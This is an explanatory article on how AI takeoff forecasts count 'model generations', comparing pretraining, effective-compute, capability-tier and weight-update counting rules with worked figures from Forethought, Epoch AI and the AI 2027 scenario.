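# What counts as a new AI model generation in takeoff forecasts

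## Takeoff forecasts and the unit they count in

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from automating AI research to far exceeding humans, and the word also refers to the speed of that change. A takeoff forecast projects that speed. Most such forecasts start from the idea that once AI systems do the research that improves AI systems, each improvement helps to bring about the next. Readers often summarize the result as a number of model generations in a number of months. That summary is ambiguous because people use "generation" for at least four different things.

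The number of model generations in AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, depends on what counts as a new one. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds Agent-3 in March 2027, Agent-4 in September and Agent-5 in November. Counting only models trained from scratch gives no new generation in the eight months after Agent-3 appears, because Agent-4 begins as a copy of Agent-3 and the company decides in June against starting new giant training runs. Counting every change to the model gives about 245, one a day, if the daily updates that OpenBrain introduces with Agent-2 in January continue through the autumn.

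### How a developer makes a large model

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training starts with pretraining. The developer sets the weights to random values, then has the network predict text word by word over a body of data about the size of the internet, adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. Early on, the network learns little more than simple continuations, such as following "Pleased to meet" with "you". By the end, it can imitate almost any kind of writing and has absorbed a great deal of knowledge. According to *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), pretraining the most powerful systems takes several months of continuous work in large data centres.

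Post-training is everything the developer does to the same weights after pretraining. It includes teaching the model to follow instructions, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. In early 2025, Eth and Davidson described post-training as far shorter than pretraining, but growing longer and more central to what a model can do. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report, improvements in capability now come increasingly from post-training. A model can therefore get much better without a new pretraining run, so the choice of counting rule matters more now than it did when each notable model came out of its own pretraining run.

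During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at one moment. A checkpoint is an ordinary file, though a very large one, so the developer can copy it, run many copies of the model at once, or train one copy further while the others work. In AI 2027, Chinese agents steal a checkpoint of Agent-2, about three terabytes, in less than two hours.

Release is the last step, if it happens at all, and means that the developer lets people outside the company use some checkpoint. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 in-house to speed up its own research, and most of the world learns of it late. Release dates can thus lag well behind the dates on which systems start doing research, which are the dates a takeoff forecast needs. The end of training is not clear-cut either. *AI 2027* calls "finishes training" a bit of a misnomer for Agent-1, since OpenBrain keeps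 updating it to newer versions that have been trained on additional data or partially retrained to patch weaknesses.

### Compute, software and effective compute

Developers measure the computing power used in training in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. AI 2027 gives $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP for training OpenAI's GPT-3 and $2 \times 10^{25}$ for GPT-4, about 67 times as much. Forecasters usually state such ratios in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and this one is about 1.8. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a dataset of notable models, and the first model it estimated to have used more than $10^{26}$ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025.

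AI models improve through more compute and through software progress, which Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* defines as getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data. Forethought is a non-profit research group that has published much of the modelling on this subject. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate by Epoch that training efficiency for language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval from five to fourteen months. They think the true rate is faster because the estimate leaves out gains from post-training, and they settle on a doubling time of roughly six months.

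A developer can use an efficiency gain to train an equally good model with less compute, as OpenAI mostly did in moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo, or to train a better model with the same compute. Forecasters count extra chips and better algorithms on a single scale by using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If a developer uses $10^{26}$ FLOP on a training run, with methods that need a tenth of the compute that older methods needed for the same result, the run has $10^{27}$ FLOP of effective compute relative to the older methods. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that effective compute for AI training has recently grown about tenfold a year.

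"The same result" means the same level of capability, so measuring software efficiency requires first choosing a way to measure capability. Two forecasters who agree on the facts of every training run can still disagree about how much effective compute separates the first from the last if they measure capability differently. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, acknowledged this problem in a 2026 update to its forecasting model. It also called the idea that training compute is one number that determines capability "increasingly fraught", and its website now shows a score that combines many benchmarks by default instead of effective compute.

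### The progress multiplier

The progress multiplier links AI's help with research to the calendar. It is how many times faster software progress runs with AI help than with humans alone. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) defined it as the number N for which a company would make as much algorithmic progress in N weeks without any AI from after 2024 as in one week with it, with little compute added in either case. The definition covers the whole research process, including the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to run, so AI that writes code a hundred times faster yields a multiplier far below a hundred.

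With a multiplier of 10, a company makes about ten months of software progress in one month. OpenBrain reaches that multiplier in June 2027, but its overall progress speeds up only about fivefold. This is because in the scenario roughly half of normal AI progress comes from software, and the other half comes from compute growth, which does not speed up.

The multiplier is a relative speed and doesn't determine how far progress can go. The scenario illustrates this with a multiplier of 100. If human research had been halving the cost of training a GPT-4-class model every year, the cost would now halve every 3.65 days. The scenario's guess is that this might happen five to ten times before the easy gains ran out. The company would then have done five to ten years of human research in a few weeks, and after that it would be stuck. Whether those weeks include many new generations, one or none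 depends on what the reader counts as a generation.

### Three kinds of forecast

Many takeoff forecasts are continuous growth models. Their equations produce a smooth curve in which research effort raises software efficiency and better software raises research effort. Tom Davidson's compute-centric model, which Open Philanthropy published, calculates the length of takeoff roughly as a distance divided by an average speed, where the distance runs from AI that could readily perform 20% of tasks to AI that could perform all of them. Forethought's later work on a software intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates through software alone on a fixed stock of chips, assumes that 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains remain once AI research is fully automated. That equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace of tenfold a year.

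Each point on the curve is a level of effective compute or efficiency, and the curve does not show where one model generation replaces another. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that they simplify by letting their variables grow continuously, although real growth should come in small steps. Adding training time to the equations does not by itself remove this simplification. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) includes a spreadsheet in which half the compute goes to finding better algorithms and half to continual retraining. This slows the explosion, but total effective training compute still climbs smoothly, and no point marks the arrival of a new model. The AI Futures Project's 2026 update goes further and simulates the leading model's training run, because a software improvement has no effect until a developer trains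 a model with it. This change made the projected takeoff somewhat slower.

Some growth models include milestones whose names sound like AI generations. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) names an Automated Coder, which could replace a company's entire coding staff, then a Superhuman AI Researcher, and eventually artificial superintelligence. These are thresholds on a continuous curve, and the forecasters could move one or add another without changing the curve.

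A tier-to-tier forecast builds its calculation around such thresholds. Kokotajlo and Lifland use four capability tiers, defined relative to human experts and running from a superhuman coder to artificial superintelligence. For each gap between tiers, they first estimate how long human researchers would need to cross it with no extra compute. They then shorten that time by a progress multiplier that rises during the crossing. Their central guess is that humans alone would take about four years to get from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher. With the multiplier rising from 5 to 25, their simulation gives a median of 0.3 years. In a disclaimer added in December 2025, they acknowledge that both the four years and the multipliers rest heavily on judgement.

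The discrete steps in this kind of forecast are levels of ability, and a tier need not match a particular model. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher or very close to one, in which case a single system would reach two tiers at once. A company could also train several models between one tier and the next.

Only written scenarios contain named systems that characters can test, steal or switch off. That makes them the natural place to look for generations, but they can mislead, because the authors decide when a system has changed enough to deserve a new name. No single rule explains the names Agent-3, Agent-4 and Agent-5. Agent-3 gets its name when OpenBrain builds in a new way for the model to reason without writing its thoughts out as text. Agent-4 shares Agent-3's pretraining setup and gets a new name because it has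 had much more and better post-training. Agent-5 gets one because Agent-4 has rewritten much of its weights as readable computer code.

Scenarios also differ in purpose. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* aimed at predictive accuracy, while its later scenario, *AI 2040*, sets out what the group thinks governments should do. In its 2026 update, the group judged that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. A slower pace would delay Agent-3 and Agent-5, but readers with different counting rules would still disagree about how many generations separate them.

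### Four counting rules and two outputs

A counting rule is the condition a forecaster or reader uses to decide that a new generation has begun. Forecasters and readers use four such rules, some openly and others only by implication.

- Under the pretraining rule, a generation begins when a developer starts a fresh pretraining run from random weights.
- Under the effective-compute rule, a generation begins each time effective compute has grown by a fixed factor, such as a hundredfold, since the last one began.
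- Under the capability-tier rule, a generation begins when some AI system first meets the definition of the next named tier.
- Under the weight-update rule, a generation begins whenever the developer changes the weights of the system in use.

Each rule gives a generation interval, which is the calendar time from the start of one generation to the start of the next, and a generation count, which is the number of generations that begin in a stated window. If the interval is constant, the count is the length of the window divided by the interval, so daily updates over 245 days make 245 generations. The interval rarely stays constant during takeoff, so for most rules the count has to be found by adding up intervals of different lengths until they fill the window.

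Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes Davidson's work as picturing a compounding loop in which each generation of AI could design the next. The number of generations is then the number of times an AI system hands over to a successor it helped to make, and the interval between them is the time people have to examine a system before another replaces it. OpenBrain's safety plan depends on both. The company intends to use each model to help align the next, or give it the goals its makers intend, and later puts Agent-3 in charge of testing Agent-4. Human checkers need several days to review one day of Agent-3's work.

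Examiners have time to test a model at length when handovers come eight months apart, but almost none when they come daily. A day's training changes a model far less than a new pretraining run does, so most of what the examiners learned the day before probably still holds, though they can't be sure. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's team tests Agent-3 for months before its strengths and weaknesses become clear. If the daily updates continue during that time, the weights will have changed dozens of times between the first test and the last.

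## A generation as a fresh pretraining run

The pretraining rule, which counts only fresh runs from random weights, is the strictest of the four. Later training of the same weights never starts another generation, however much the model improves. To apply the rule, a reader needs to know only whether each model's training started from random weights, and doesn't need to measure capability.

Two activities fill the time between one fresh run and the next. The company looks for methods good enough to justify a new model, and it carries out the training. Let $R$ be the research time and $T$ the length of the run. If the company does one and then the other, the generation interval is

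$$I = R + T.$$

If it researches the next model while the current one trains, the interval is whichever takes longer:

$$I = \max(R, T).$$

Suppose research takes 12 months and a pretraining run takes three. The interval between generations is 15 months if they happen in series and 12 if they overlap. If AI repeatedly doubles research speed while the run stays at three months, the serial interval falls from 15 months to 9, then 6, then 4.5, and never reaches three. The overlapping interval falls from 12 months to 6, then to 3, and stays there.

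If a company trains one model at a time and each pretraining run takes time $T$, its generations are at least $T$ apart. It can therefore complete at most $W/T$ runs in a window of length $W$, no matter how fast its research goes.

The ceiling applies to runs done one after another. A company with enough chips can train several models side by side, and some do. In April 2026 Elon Musk posted that Colossus 2, a data centre belonging to his company SpaceXAI, was training seven models at once, from an image generator to what looked like a language model with 10 trillion weights. Basenor's *SpaceXAI Colossus 2 Is Training 7 AI Models at Once* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog for Tesla owners, reports the claim. Such runs can yield several fresh models in one month. None of them can help design the others, though, and a takeoff forecast depends on chains in which each model helps make its successor.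 The floor still holds for such a chain. Overlap also weakens the chain a little, because research done while a model trains is done by the model before it.

### Six doublings in place of five

One objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AI research can't keep accelerating if every new generation needs months of training. Tom Davidson examined this objection in March 2025 in the retraining note for Forethought, which he published as rough work for feedback.

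He starts with a semi-endogenous growth model, a standard tool in economics in which each improvement makes the next one harder to find. He then asks how many times software must double before the pace of software progress doubles, where a lower number means faster acceleration. His median estimate once AI has fully automated AI research is about five, but he thinks it could be as low as two or higher than ten.

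That estimate ignores training time. To include it, Davidson treats research and retraining as serial steps, which he knows is a simplification, and asks what it would take to double the speed of the whole cycle. Both steps have to take half as long. Five software doublings halve the research step. The company needs a sixth to halve the retraining step, and it uses that one to train an equally capable model with half the compute, and so in half the time, instead of a more capable model.

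With retraining, the pace of progress thus doubles every six software doublings instead of every five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer. Because retraining always adds one doubling, it has the largest proportional effect on the fastest forecasts. If software had to double only once before the pace doubled, retraining would raise that to twice. The effect is smaller in more gradual forecasts. With the median values in Forethought's larger model of August 2025, which has no retraining step, the pace initially doubles after roughly 20 software doublings, and one more would add about 5%.

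Davidson's argument depends on the company keeping all its chips busy on the smaller job. Each training step uses the weights the previous step produced, so only the work within a step can spread across more chips. He acknowledges that if developers can't parallelise training enough, retraining could slow an explosion much more.

### The toy model

A second analysis in the same Forethought note gives a much less reassuring answer. In its scenario, a company has just trained an AI that can fully automate AI research, using $10^{29}$ FLOP over 100 days. That is nearly 300 times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for Grok 3. When the run ends, its chips become available for other work. In one spreadsheet, the company uses all of them for research, and each better algorithm immediately improves its AI workers. In the other, half the chips are used for research and the other half keep training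 the model.

With retraining, progress is slow at first because new training has to add to a run that already took 100 days. The model's accumulated effective compute is $1.6 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP after 60 days, $2.5 \times 10^{29}$ after 100 and $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ after 200. (Davidson's text gives a hundredfold rise by day 200, but his table shows a thirteenfold rise.) As effective compute grows, the AI workers become more productive and find better algorithms sooner, and those algorithms increase the effective compute added by each further day of training.

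In both spreadsheets, the equations imply that software grows to infinity by a finite date. Davidson uses that date as the end of the explosion, although real progress would reach some limit earlier.

| Software doublings before the pace doubles (N) | Months to the end point, no retraining | With retraining, first run of 100 days | With retraining, first run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
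| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long when the first run lasts 100 days, and two to two and a half times as long when it lasts 30 days. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months of full automation, unless runs have already become much shorter by then or companies get large gains from post-training and from running models more efficiently. His median of five doublings is beyond the slowest row of the table, so his central case would presumably take longer than 27 months.

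Davidson traces the gap between the threefold and 20% delays to what each analysis assumes about the years before full automation. In the serial analysis, software progress speeds up gradually and the company shortens its training runs along the way, so they are already brief when AI takes over the research. The toy model assumes a three-month run when software is already improving ten times faster than in early 2025. The more suddenly one expects automation to arrive, the more weight the toy model deserves relative to the serial analysis.

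The note leaves out that the half-and-half split also accounts for part of the gap. Giving research half as many chips doubles the time to the end point even if training takes no time. In the row for N = 3, that alone turns 5 months into 10, the result in the 30-day variant. The split is an assumption, and there is little evidence to check it against. Epoch AI used stock-market listing documents from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, to compare their spending on final training runs with their total research compute. A company that can learn from those ahead of it should need fewer experiments and put more of its compute into training. Only MiniMax's figures fit that expectation, and with three data points Epoch AI called the evidence inconclusive.

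### A retraining model without runs

Eth and Davidson describe retraining in the toy model as continuous and cumulative, so the company never starts again from random weights. Under the pretraining rule, the 16 months in the row for N = 3 contain no new generation. Neither do the 5 months without retraining, in which all the gains come from changes that need no new run.

By the note's numbers, starting over would be slower. A fresh run begun on the first day, on half the chips and with no better algorithms, would have used $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP after 100 days, half of what went into the model it was meant to replace. By day 60, better algorithms make each FLOP worth four of the original ones. A fresh 100-day run begun then, with that day's algorithms, would reach $2 \times 10^{29}$ effective FLOP on day 160. The continuously trained model passes that level before day 100, more than 60 days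 earlier.

Continuous training has this advantage because the model keeps what it has already learned. That assumption is reasonable when the improvement is better data or a better training recipe, but doubtful for a new network design, which may not be able to use the old weights. Davidson mentions that Ege Erdil, a researcher who has worked on models of AI progress, built a version in which the company must retrain from scratch, but the note doesn't report its results. A reader would need that version to count generations by this rule.

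With 100-day runs, Davidson's window is sixteen months, or about 487 days, which fits four consecutive runs and 87 days of a fifth. With 30-day runs, the window is ten months, or about 304 days, which fits ten runs, with an eleventh just begun. The shorter runs give more than twice as many generations in less than two-thirds of the time. A developer who had to start pretraining over for each generation would need a longer window, and more runs would fit into it.

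### What a shorter run costs

Assuming that training runs stay the same length is pessimistic, since a company in a race would want to shorten them, even if it had to give up some capability. Eth and Davidson give an example with two-month runs and a thirtyfold gain in training efficiency. The company could use the whole gain to train a more powerful model, or it could cut the run to about 20 days and use the remaining factor of ten to train a larger model.

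The company in the example has given up a factor of three in effective compute, which is a little under six months of progress at the recent growth rate of tenfold a year. Cutting a 100-day run to a single day would take a factor of a hundred, or two years of progress at the same rate. That would use up two of the 6 to 16 orders of magnitude that Forethought assumes remain after full automation.

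A company could also shorten its runs a little each time. If every run takes $k$ times as long as the one before it, with $k$ below 1, the total time for any number of runs stays under

$$\frac{T_1}{1-k},$$

where $T_1$ is the length of the first run. Eth and Davidson work this out for a first run of two months. With $k = 0.9$, an unlimited number of runs takes 20 months, and with $k = 0.75$ it takes eight. Ten runs would take about 13 months in the first case and seven and a half in the second, against 20 months if every run took two. The ceiling on the count disappears, even though the window is finite.

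This calculation is only about time and doesn't guarantee that each model is better than the last. With $k = 0.75$, training efficiency has to rise by a third between one run and the next just for the new model to match the old one. Eth and Davidson add that each doubling of cumulative research must still yield more than one doubling of software after the company has used part of its gains to train faster. They concede that meeting this condition might rule out making runs ever shorter.

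A company would also want to use only some of its gains to shorten training runs. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that efficiency gains alone eventually run into a Baumol effect, where the tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back everything else, however cheap the automated tasks become. If a company used every doubling for faster runs, it would produce the same model more quickly each time, and that model would still be unable to do those tasks, so some doublings have to go into capability.

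How short should a run be, then? Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* treats this as a choice of starting date. A researcher has to deliver a model by some deadline. Starting early gives a longer run, and waiting gives better hardware and algorithms. If the effective compute that a given budget buys per day grows at a continuous rate $g$, a run of length $T$ that ends at the deadline $D$ produces effective compute proportional to

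$$T\,e^{g(D-T)},$$

which is largest when $T = 1/g$. In a later update, Epoch AI put algorithmic progress at threefold a year and the gain in hardware price-performance at 1.35-fold. Together they give $g \approx 1.4$ per year and a best run length of 8.6 months, with a confidence interval from 6.1 to 14.2.

Under this formula, the best run length is inversely proportional to the pace of progress, as Davidson's serial analysis assumes. If software doubles every month on a fixed stock of chips, as it does at the start of his toy model, the best length is about 44 days, and a company that foresaw this pace would not plan a 100-day run.

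However, developers may not choose run lengths this way. The post *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* compared Epoch AI's model with past training runs. The lengths of those runs were consistent with all but the shortest of the model's upper limits, but the post argues that two of the assumptions are false and that the data do not support the model's account of how researchers behave. The 44-day figure is better treated as a sign of which way run lengths would move than as a forecast.

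### Run lengths and release gaps since 2023

Davidson's note relies on two observations from early 2025, that training a leading model takes about three months and that one to two years pass between releases of frontier models. Epoch AI's table of notable models supports the first. GPT-3 trained for 15 days in 2020, but GPT-4 took 95 days, Gemini 1.0 Ultra 100, Llama 3.1 405B 89 and Grok 3 90. The table leaves out models fine-tuned from existing ones, so it is close to a list of generations under the pretraining rule.

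Training compute rose about 17-fold between GPT-4 and Grok 3, but the training run got no longer because the companies used more and faster chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data that GPT-4 trained on around 25,000 chips, and an estimate that a run of $10^{27}$ FLOP would need at least 200,000. It attributes a pause in pretraining growth partly to a chip shortage and partly to the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

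Epoch AI found that training times for frontier language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and projected that they would reach its nine-month limit around 2027. Tadepalli reports that AI companies already say AI speeds up their internal research. In the serial analysis, companies shorten their runs as research speeds up. Published run lengths show no sign of this so far, but the latest in Epoch AI's table are for models from mid-2025, and companies had little reason to give up capability for speed while progress was only modestly faster.

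The second observation is out of date. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (Goldman, 2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, six weeks after GPT-5.4. That gap is less than half the length of GPT-4's training run. Either the two models' training overlapped or at least one of them reused older weights, and the release dates alone don't show which.

Musk's posts about his company's Grok models give the ends of training runs, which are better evidence than releases, though this evidence reaches the public through the same vendor's blog. Basenor's *Grok V9-Medium (1.5T) Finishes Training, Release in 2-3 Weeks* (2026) relays a post of 25 May 2026 saying that a model with 1.5 trillion weights had finished training. Basenor's *xAI's 2T Model* (2026) relays another, of 18 July, saying that a model with 2 trillion would finish its initial run the following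 week. The models differ in size, so they are probably separate fresh runs, and they ended about two months apart. The posts don't give the starting dates, which the pretraining rule counts.

If these companies now start each fresh run before the previous one finishes, the serial formula no longer describes how they work. In the overlapping formula, once research takes less time than training, faster research doesn't bring the next generation sooner, but a shorter run or a second cluster does. With a second cluster, though, the models on the two clusters can't learn from each other.

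### Borderline cases

The rule is clear as long as developers pretrain a model once, post-train it briefly and then start again, but several common practices don't fit that pattern.

A developer can go back to a saved checkpoint and continue pretraining it on more data. That run doesn't start from random weights, so under the rule it doesn't produce a new generation, whatever the result. The graph for the retraining case in Davidson's toy model shows effective training compute reaching a factor of about a billion by day 500, and the model still belongs to the generation it began in. A developer could also keep most of a trained network and add new parts with random weights. Eth and Davidson expect that companies might find ways to modify parts of existing systems if training from scratch became a bottleneck. The rule doesn't settle whether a partly fresh model is a new generation. Someone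 using it would have to set an arbitrary threshold, such as a minimum share of weights that started at random.

The rule can overcount generations when developers use distillation, which trains a smaller network, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. If the student starts from random weights, its training is a fresh run, so the rule counts it as a new generation. But the student usually knows no more than its teacher and exists mainly because it is cheaper to run. A company that distils a large model into three such students has four generations under the rule, but perhaps only one that matters to a takeoff forecast. Excluding models that learn mainly from another model's outputs would avoid this, but it might also exclude a frontier model that learned from large amounts of AI-written text.

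Reinforcement learning is the hardest case for this definition, because it now takes up much more of the training than it did in early 2025. xAI claimed in its July 2025 launch slides that Grok 4 had the same amount of pretraining as Grok 3, so extra pretraining can't explain Grok 4's improvement. According to Basenor, the 1.5-trillion-weight Grok model finished its main training phase, then went through supplementary training on data from the coding assistant Cursor and supervised fine-tuning, with reinforcement learning still to come.

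Suppose a developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, on the same chips. A model that takes 100 days to pretrain then takes about 200 days to become useful. If its successor can't start until the finished model has helped to design it, generations are at least 200 days apart, and $T$ in the formulas has to cover both stages. If the developer instead skips the new pretraining run and does another 100 days of reinforcement learning on the old weights, it may still get a large gain. Only the first case counts as a new generation under the rule, even if the second produces the better model.

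## A generation as a fixed jump in effective compute

Under the effective-compute rule, a new generation begins each time effective compute has grown by a chosen factor, such as ten. Growth from any source counts equally, whether from a new pretraining run or another 100 days of reinforcement learning on old weights.

Suppose effective compute grows by a total factor $G$ over some window, and the step is $s$. After $N$ steps it has grown by $s^N$, so setting $s^N = G$ gives the generation count:

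$$N = \frac{\log G}{\log s}.$$

If effective compute grows by a factor $g$ every year, the generation interval, in years, is

$$I = \frac{\log s}{\log g}.$$

The two logarithms can use any base, as long as it is the same for both. $N$ is rarely a whole number. Strictly, a new generation begins only when a step is complete, so 3.7 steps make three new generations, but most of the inputs are too rough for the fraction to matter.

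In Davidson's toy model of retraining, effective compute rises 13-fold in the first 200 days without a fresh pretraining run, so there is no new generation under the pretraining rule. Under the effective-compute rule, the same rise is 3.7 generations if a generation is a 2x increase, 1.1 if it is 10x, and a little over half of one if it is 100x.

Two people who agree on how much effective compute will grow, but define a generation by different jumps, can convert one count of generations into the other without more information. A 10x jump always gives twice as many generations as a 100x jump, and a 2x jump gives about 3.3 times as many as a 10x jump.

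### Where the usual steps come from

The 2x step comes from growth models of AI research, which are used to estimate how many times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. A "software doubling" in these models is not always a doubling of effective compute. In Forethought's August 2025 paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden count software as doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. They estimate that one doubling of training efficiency is equivalent to about two of these doublings, because a developer can use it to train a more capable model, which helps more than extra copies do. They therefore convert a six-month doubling time for training efficiency into a three-month doubling time for software. Effective compute, which includes chips, doubles every 3.6 months if it grows tenfold a year. "One generation per doubling"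 could therefore mean an interval of three, 3.6 or six months on the same set of estimates, depending on which quantity is doubling.

Forecasters use the 10x step mostly because it is easy to count. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a June 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner calls the method "counting the OOMs" (orders of magnitude). He estimates that training compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year and algorithmic efficiency by another half, which together make one order of magnitude, or one 10x generation, a year.

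The 100x step comes from the numbers in OpenAI's model names. The essay's table, which uses Epoch AI's estimates, gives about $4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP for GPT-2, $3 \times 10^{23}$ for GPT-3, and between $8 \times 10^{24}$ and $4 \times 10^{25}$ for GPT-4. The jump to GPT-3 is about 75x, and the jump to GPT-4 is between 27x and 133x. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) likewise gives around 100x for each whole-number GPT generation. Both sources rely on Epoch AI's figures, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

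These are ratios of raw compute. Algorithms improved over the same years, so the steps were larger in effective compute. Situational Awareness estimates that GPT-4 used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much raw compute as GPT-2, and that better algorithms added a further factor of 10 to 100. Multiplying the two gives a factor of 30,000 to 1,000,000 over two numbered generations, or roughly 170 to 1,000 for each. The essay also expects effective compute to grow about 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4, and describes that as another jump the size of GPT-2 to GPT-4. That implies about 300x per numbered generation. Someone who uses a 100x step for effective compute because "that is how far apart the GPT models were" is applying a raw compute ratio to effective compute.

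The pattern also ended with GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, because new reasoning techniques in post-training let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. GPT-5 would therefore be a step backwards in raw compute, though a measure of effective compute can include the post-training gain. Aschenbrenner's growth curve leaves it out, because he puts post-training techniques, tools and similar improvements in a separate category, "unhobbling". Another 100x step in raw compute was also hard. Transformer calculated that a pretraining run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would need about 800,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for months, when an Epoch AI researcher put OpenAI's entire stock at around 500,000 chips.

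Some AI companies' safety policies have used smaller multiples, such as 4x, to decide when a model needs new tests. The table shows how long each of these steps takes if effective compute grows tenfold a year. It also shows how many generations fit in 6 and in 16 orders of magnitude, the ends of Forethought's range for how much software could still improve once AI has fully automated AI research.

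| Step | Interval at 10x a year | Generations in 6 orders of magnitude | Generations in 16 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 3.6 months | 20 | 53 |
| 4x | 7.2 months | 10 | 27 |
| 10x | 12 months | 6 | 16 |
| 100x | 24 months | 3 | 8 |
| 300x (a numbered GPT step, algorithms included) | 30 months | 2 | 6 |

The same forecast can contain anywhere from two to 53 new generations. Its range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of effective compute explains less than a factor of three of the difference, and the rest comes from how large a jump counts as one generation.

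### Six to sixteen orders of magnitude

Davidson and Houlden get their range by comparing an AI with a human brain. They assume that the first AI able to automate AI research takes $10^{28}$ FLOP to train. They estimate that human learning takes $10^{24}$ FLOP, based on a brain doing the equivalent of $10^{15}$ operations a second for 30 years (about $10^9$ seconds). If the AI does as much useful research as a human expert per unit of compute it runs on, its training was four orders of magnitude less efficient than the human's. They widen this to between two and six orders of magnitude because both training figures are uncertain.

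They then estimate how far human learning falls short of the best possible. The largest shortfall is in data. One rule for sizing language models is to use about 20 pieces of training data per adjustable weight, but a brain has perhaps $10^{14}$ synapses and takes in only about $10^9$ pieces of data in 30 years. If the same rule holds for brains, more data could make learning between 10 and 100,000 times as efficient. They also count gains from studying only relevant material, from better teaching material, from learning algorithms without the brain's physical limits, and from copies that share what they know directly. These estimates add up to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude, but they cut the upper figure to 10 because they may have counted some gains twice. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude between the AI and the human gives 6 to 16.

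Davidson and Houlden say this involves a fair amount of guesswork. The data item alone spans four orders of magnitude, which is two generations at 100x or 13 at 2x, and it holds only if a rule for language models also applies to brains. They also note that the gains would be far larger than any on record. Epoch AI found that the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2 improved by two orders of magnitude in three years, and found no example of a much bigger gain over any period.

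Their simulation measures the distance in doublings, using a rounder conversion than the table does. They assume four doublings of effective compute a year, although tenfold annual growth is only 3.3 doublings. The 6 to 16 orders of magnitude therefore become 24 to 64 doublings instead of 20 to 53.

All of these counts hold the number of chips fixed, and each tenfold increase in chips would add one more 10x generation. The counts also don't determine dates. If growth speeds up or slows down, the length of each generation changes, but the number of steps between the starting point and the limit stays the same.

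### Generations on a smooth curve

Three large forecasting models calculate effective compute without needing the idea of a generation: Davidson's compute-centric model (the Full Takeoff Model); Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which links AI development to the wider economy; and the AI Futures Model.

In the Full Takeoff Model and GATE, as the AI Futures Project describes them, the modeller first sets the effective compute that an AI would need to do every task, using the human brain as a guide, and divides AI research into many tasks that become automatable at lower levels of effective compute. The amount of research done at each moment depends on the share of tasks already automated and the compute available for experiments and for running AI workers. This research raises software efficiency, which is multiplied by training compute to give the new level of effective compute. More tasks are then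 automated, and the calculation repeats. The AI Futures Model differs mainly in how it sets the effective compute requirement. Instead of using the brain as a guide, it extrapolates a measure of how long a coding task an AI can complete, developed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems.

A smaller model makes the structure easier to see. Thomas Kwa wrote METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* as a stripped-down version of the AI Futures Model, with 8 parameters in place of 33. Its two equations are

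$$S'(t) = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{1-\beta}, \qquad f(t) = \sigma\big(v(\log (CS) - \log E)\big).$$

$S$ is software efficiency, $C$ is compute, and $CS$ is effective compute. $L$ is human labour, and $f$ is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Because people work only on the remaining tasks, their labour on each one grows as $f$ rises. The constants $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ determine how much labour and compute add to progress, and $\beta$ determines how much harder software becomes to improve as it gets better. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, $E$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and $v$ determines how quickly $f$ rises.

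Kwa starts the model in January 2026 with software improving fivefold a year and compute growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. At that rate a 100x step takes about 21 months. Marking generations on this curve requires a starting point as well as a step size. If one person starts from GPT-4 and another from the first AI that can automate research, they get the same intervals but may put the boundaries many months apart. They would then schedule tests for different dates under a plan to test the AI "at every new generation".

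Most of these calculations don't model training runs. In Kwa's equations, a better algorithm immediately raises $S$, and therefore effective compute. The loop behind the Full Takeoff Model and GATE treats training compute as a growing quantity and doesn't specify when a run starts or how long it lasts. The exception is the AI Futures Project's 2026 update, which simulates the leading model's training run.

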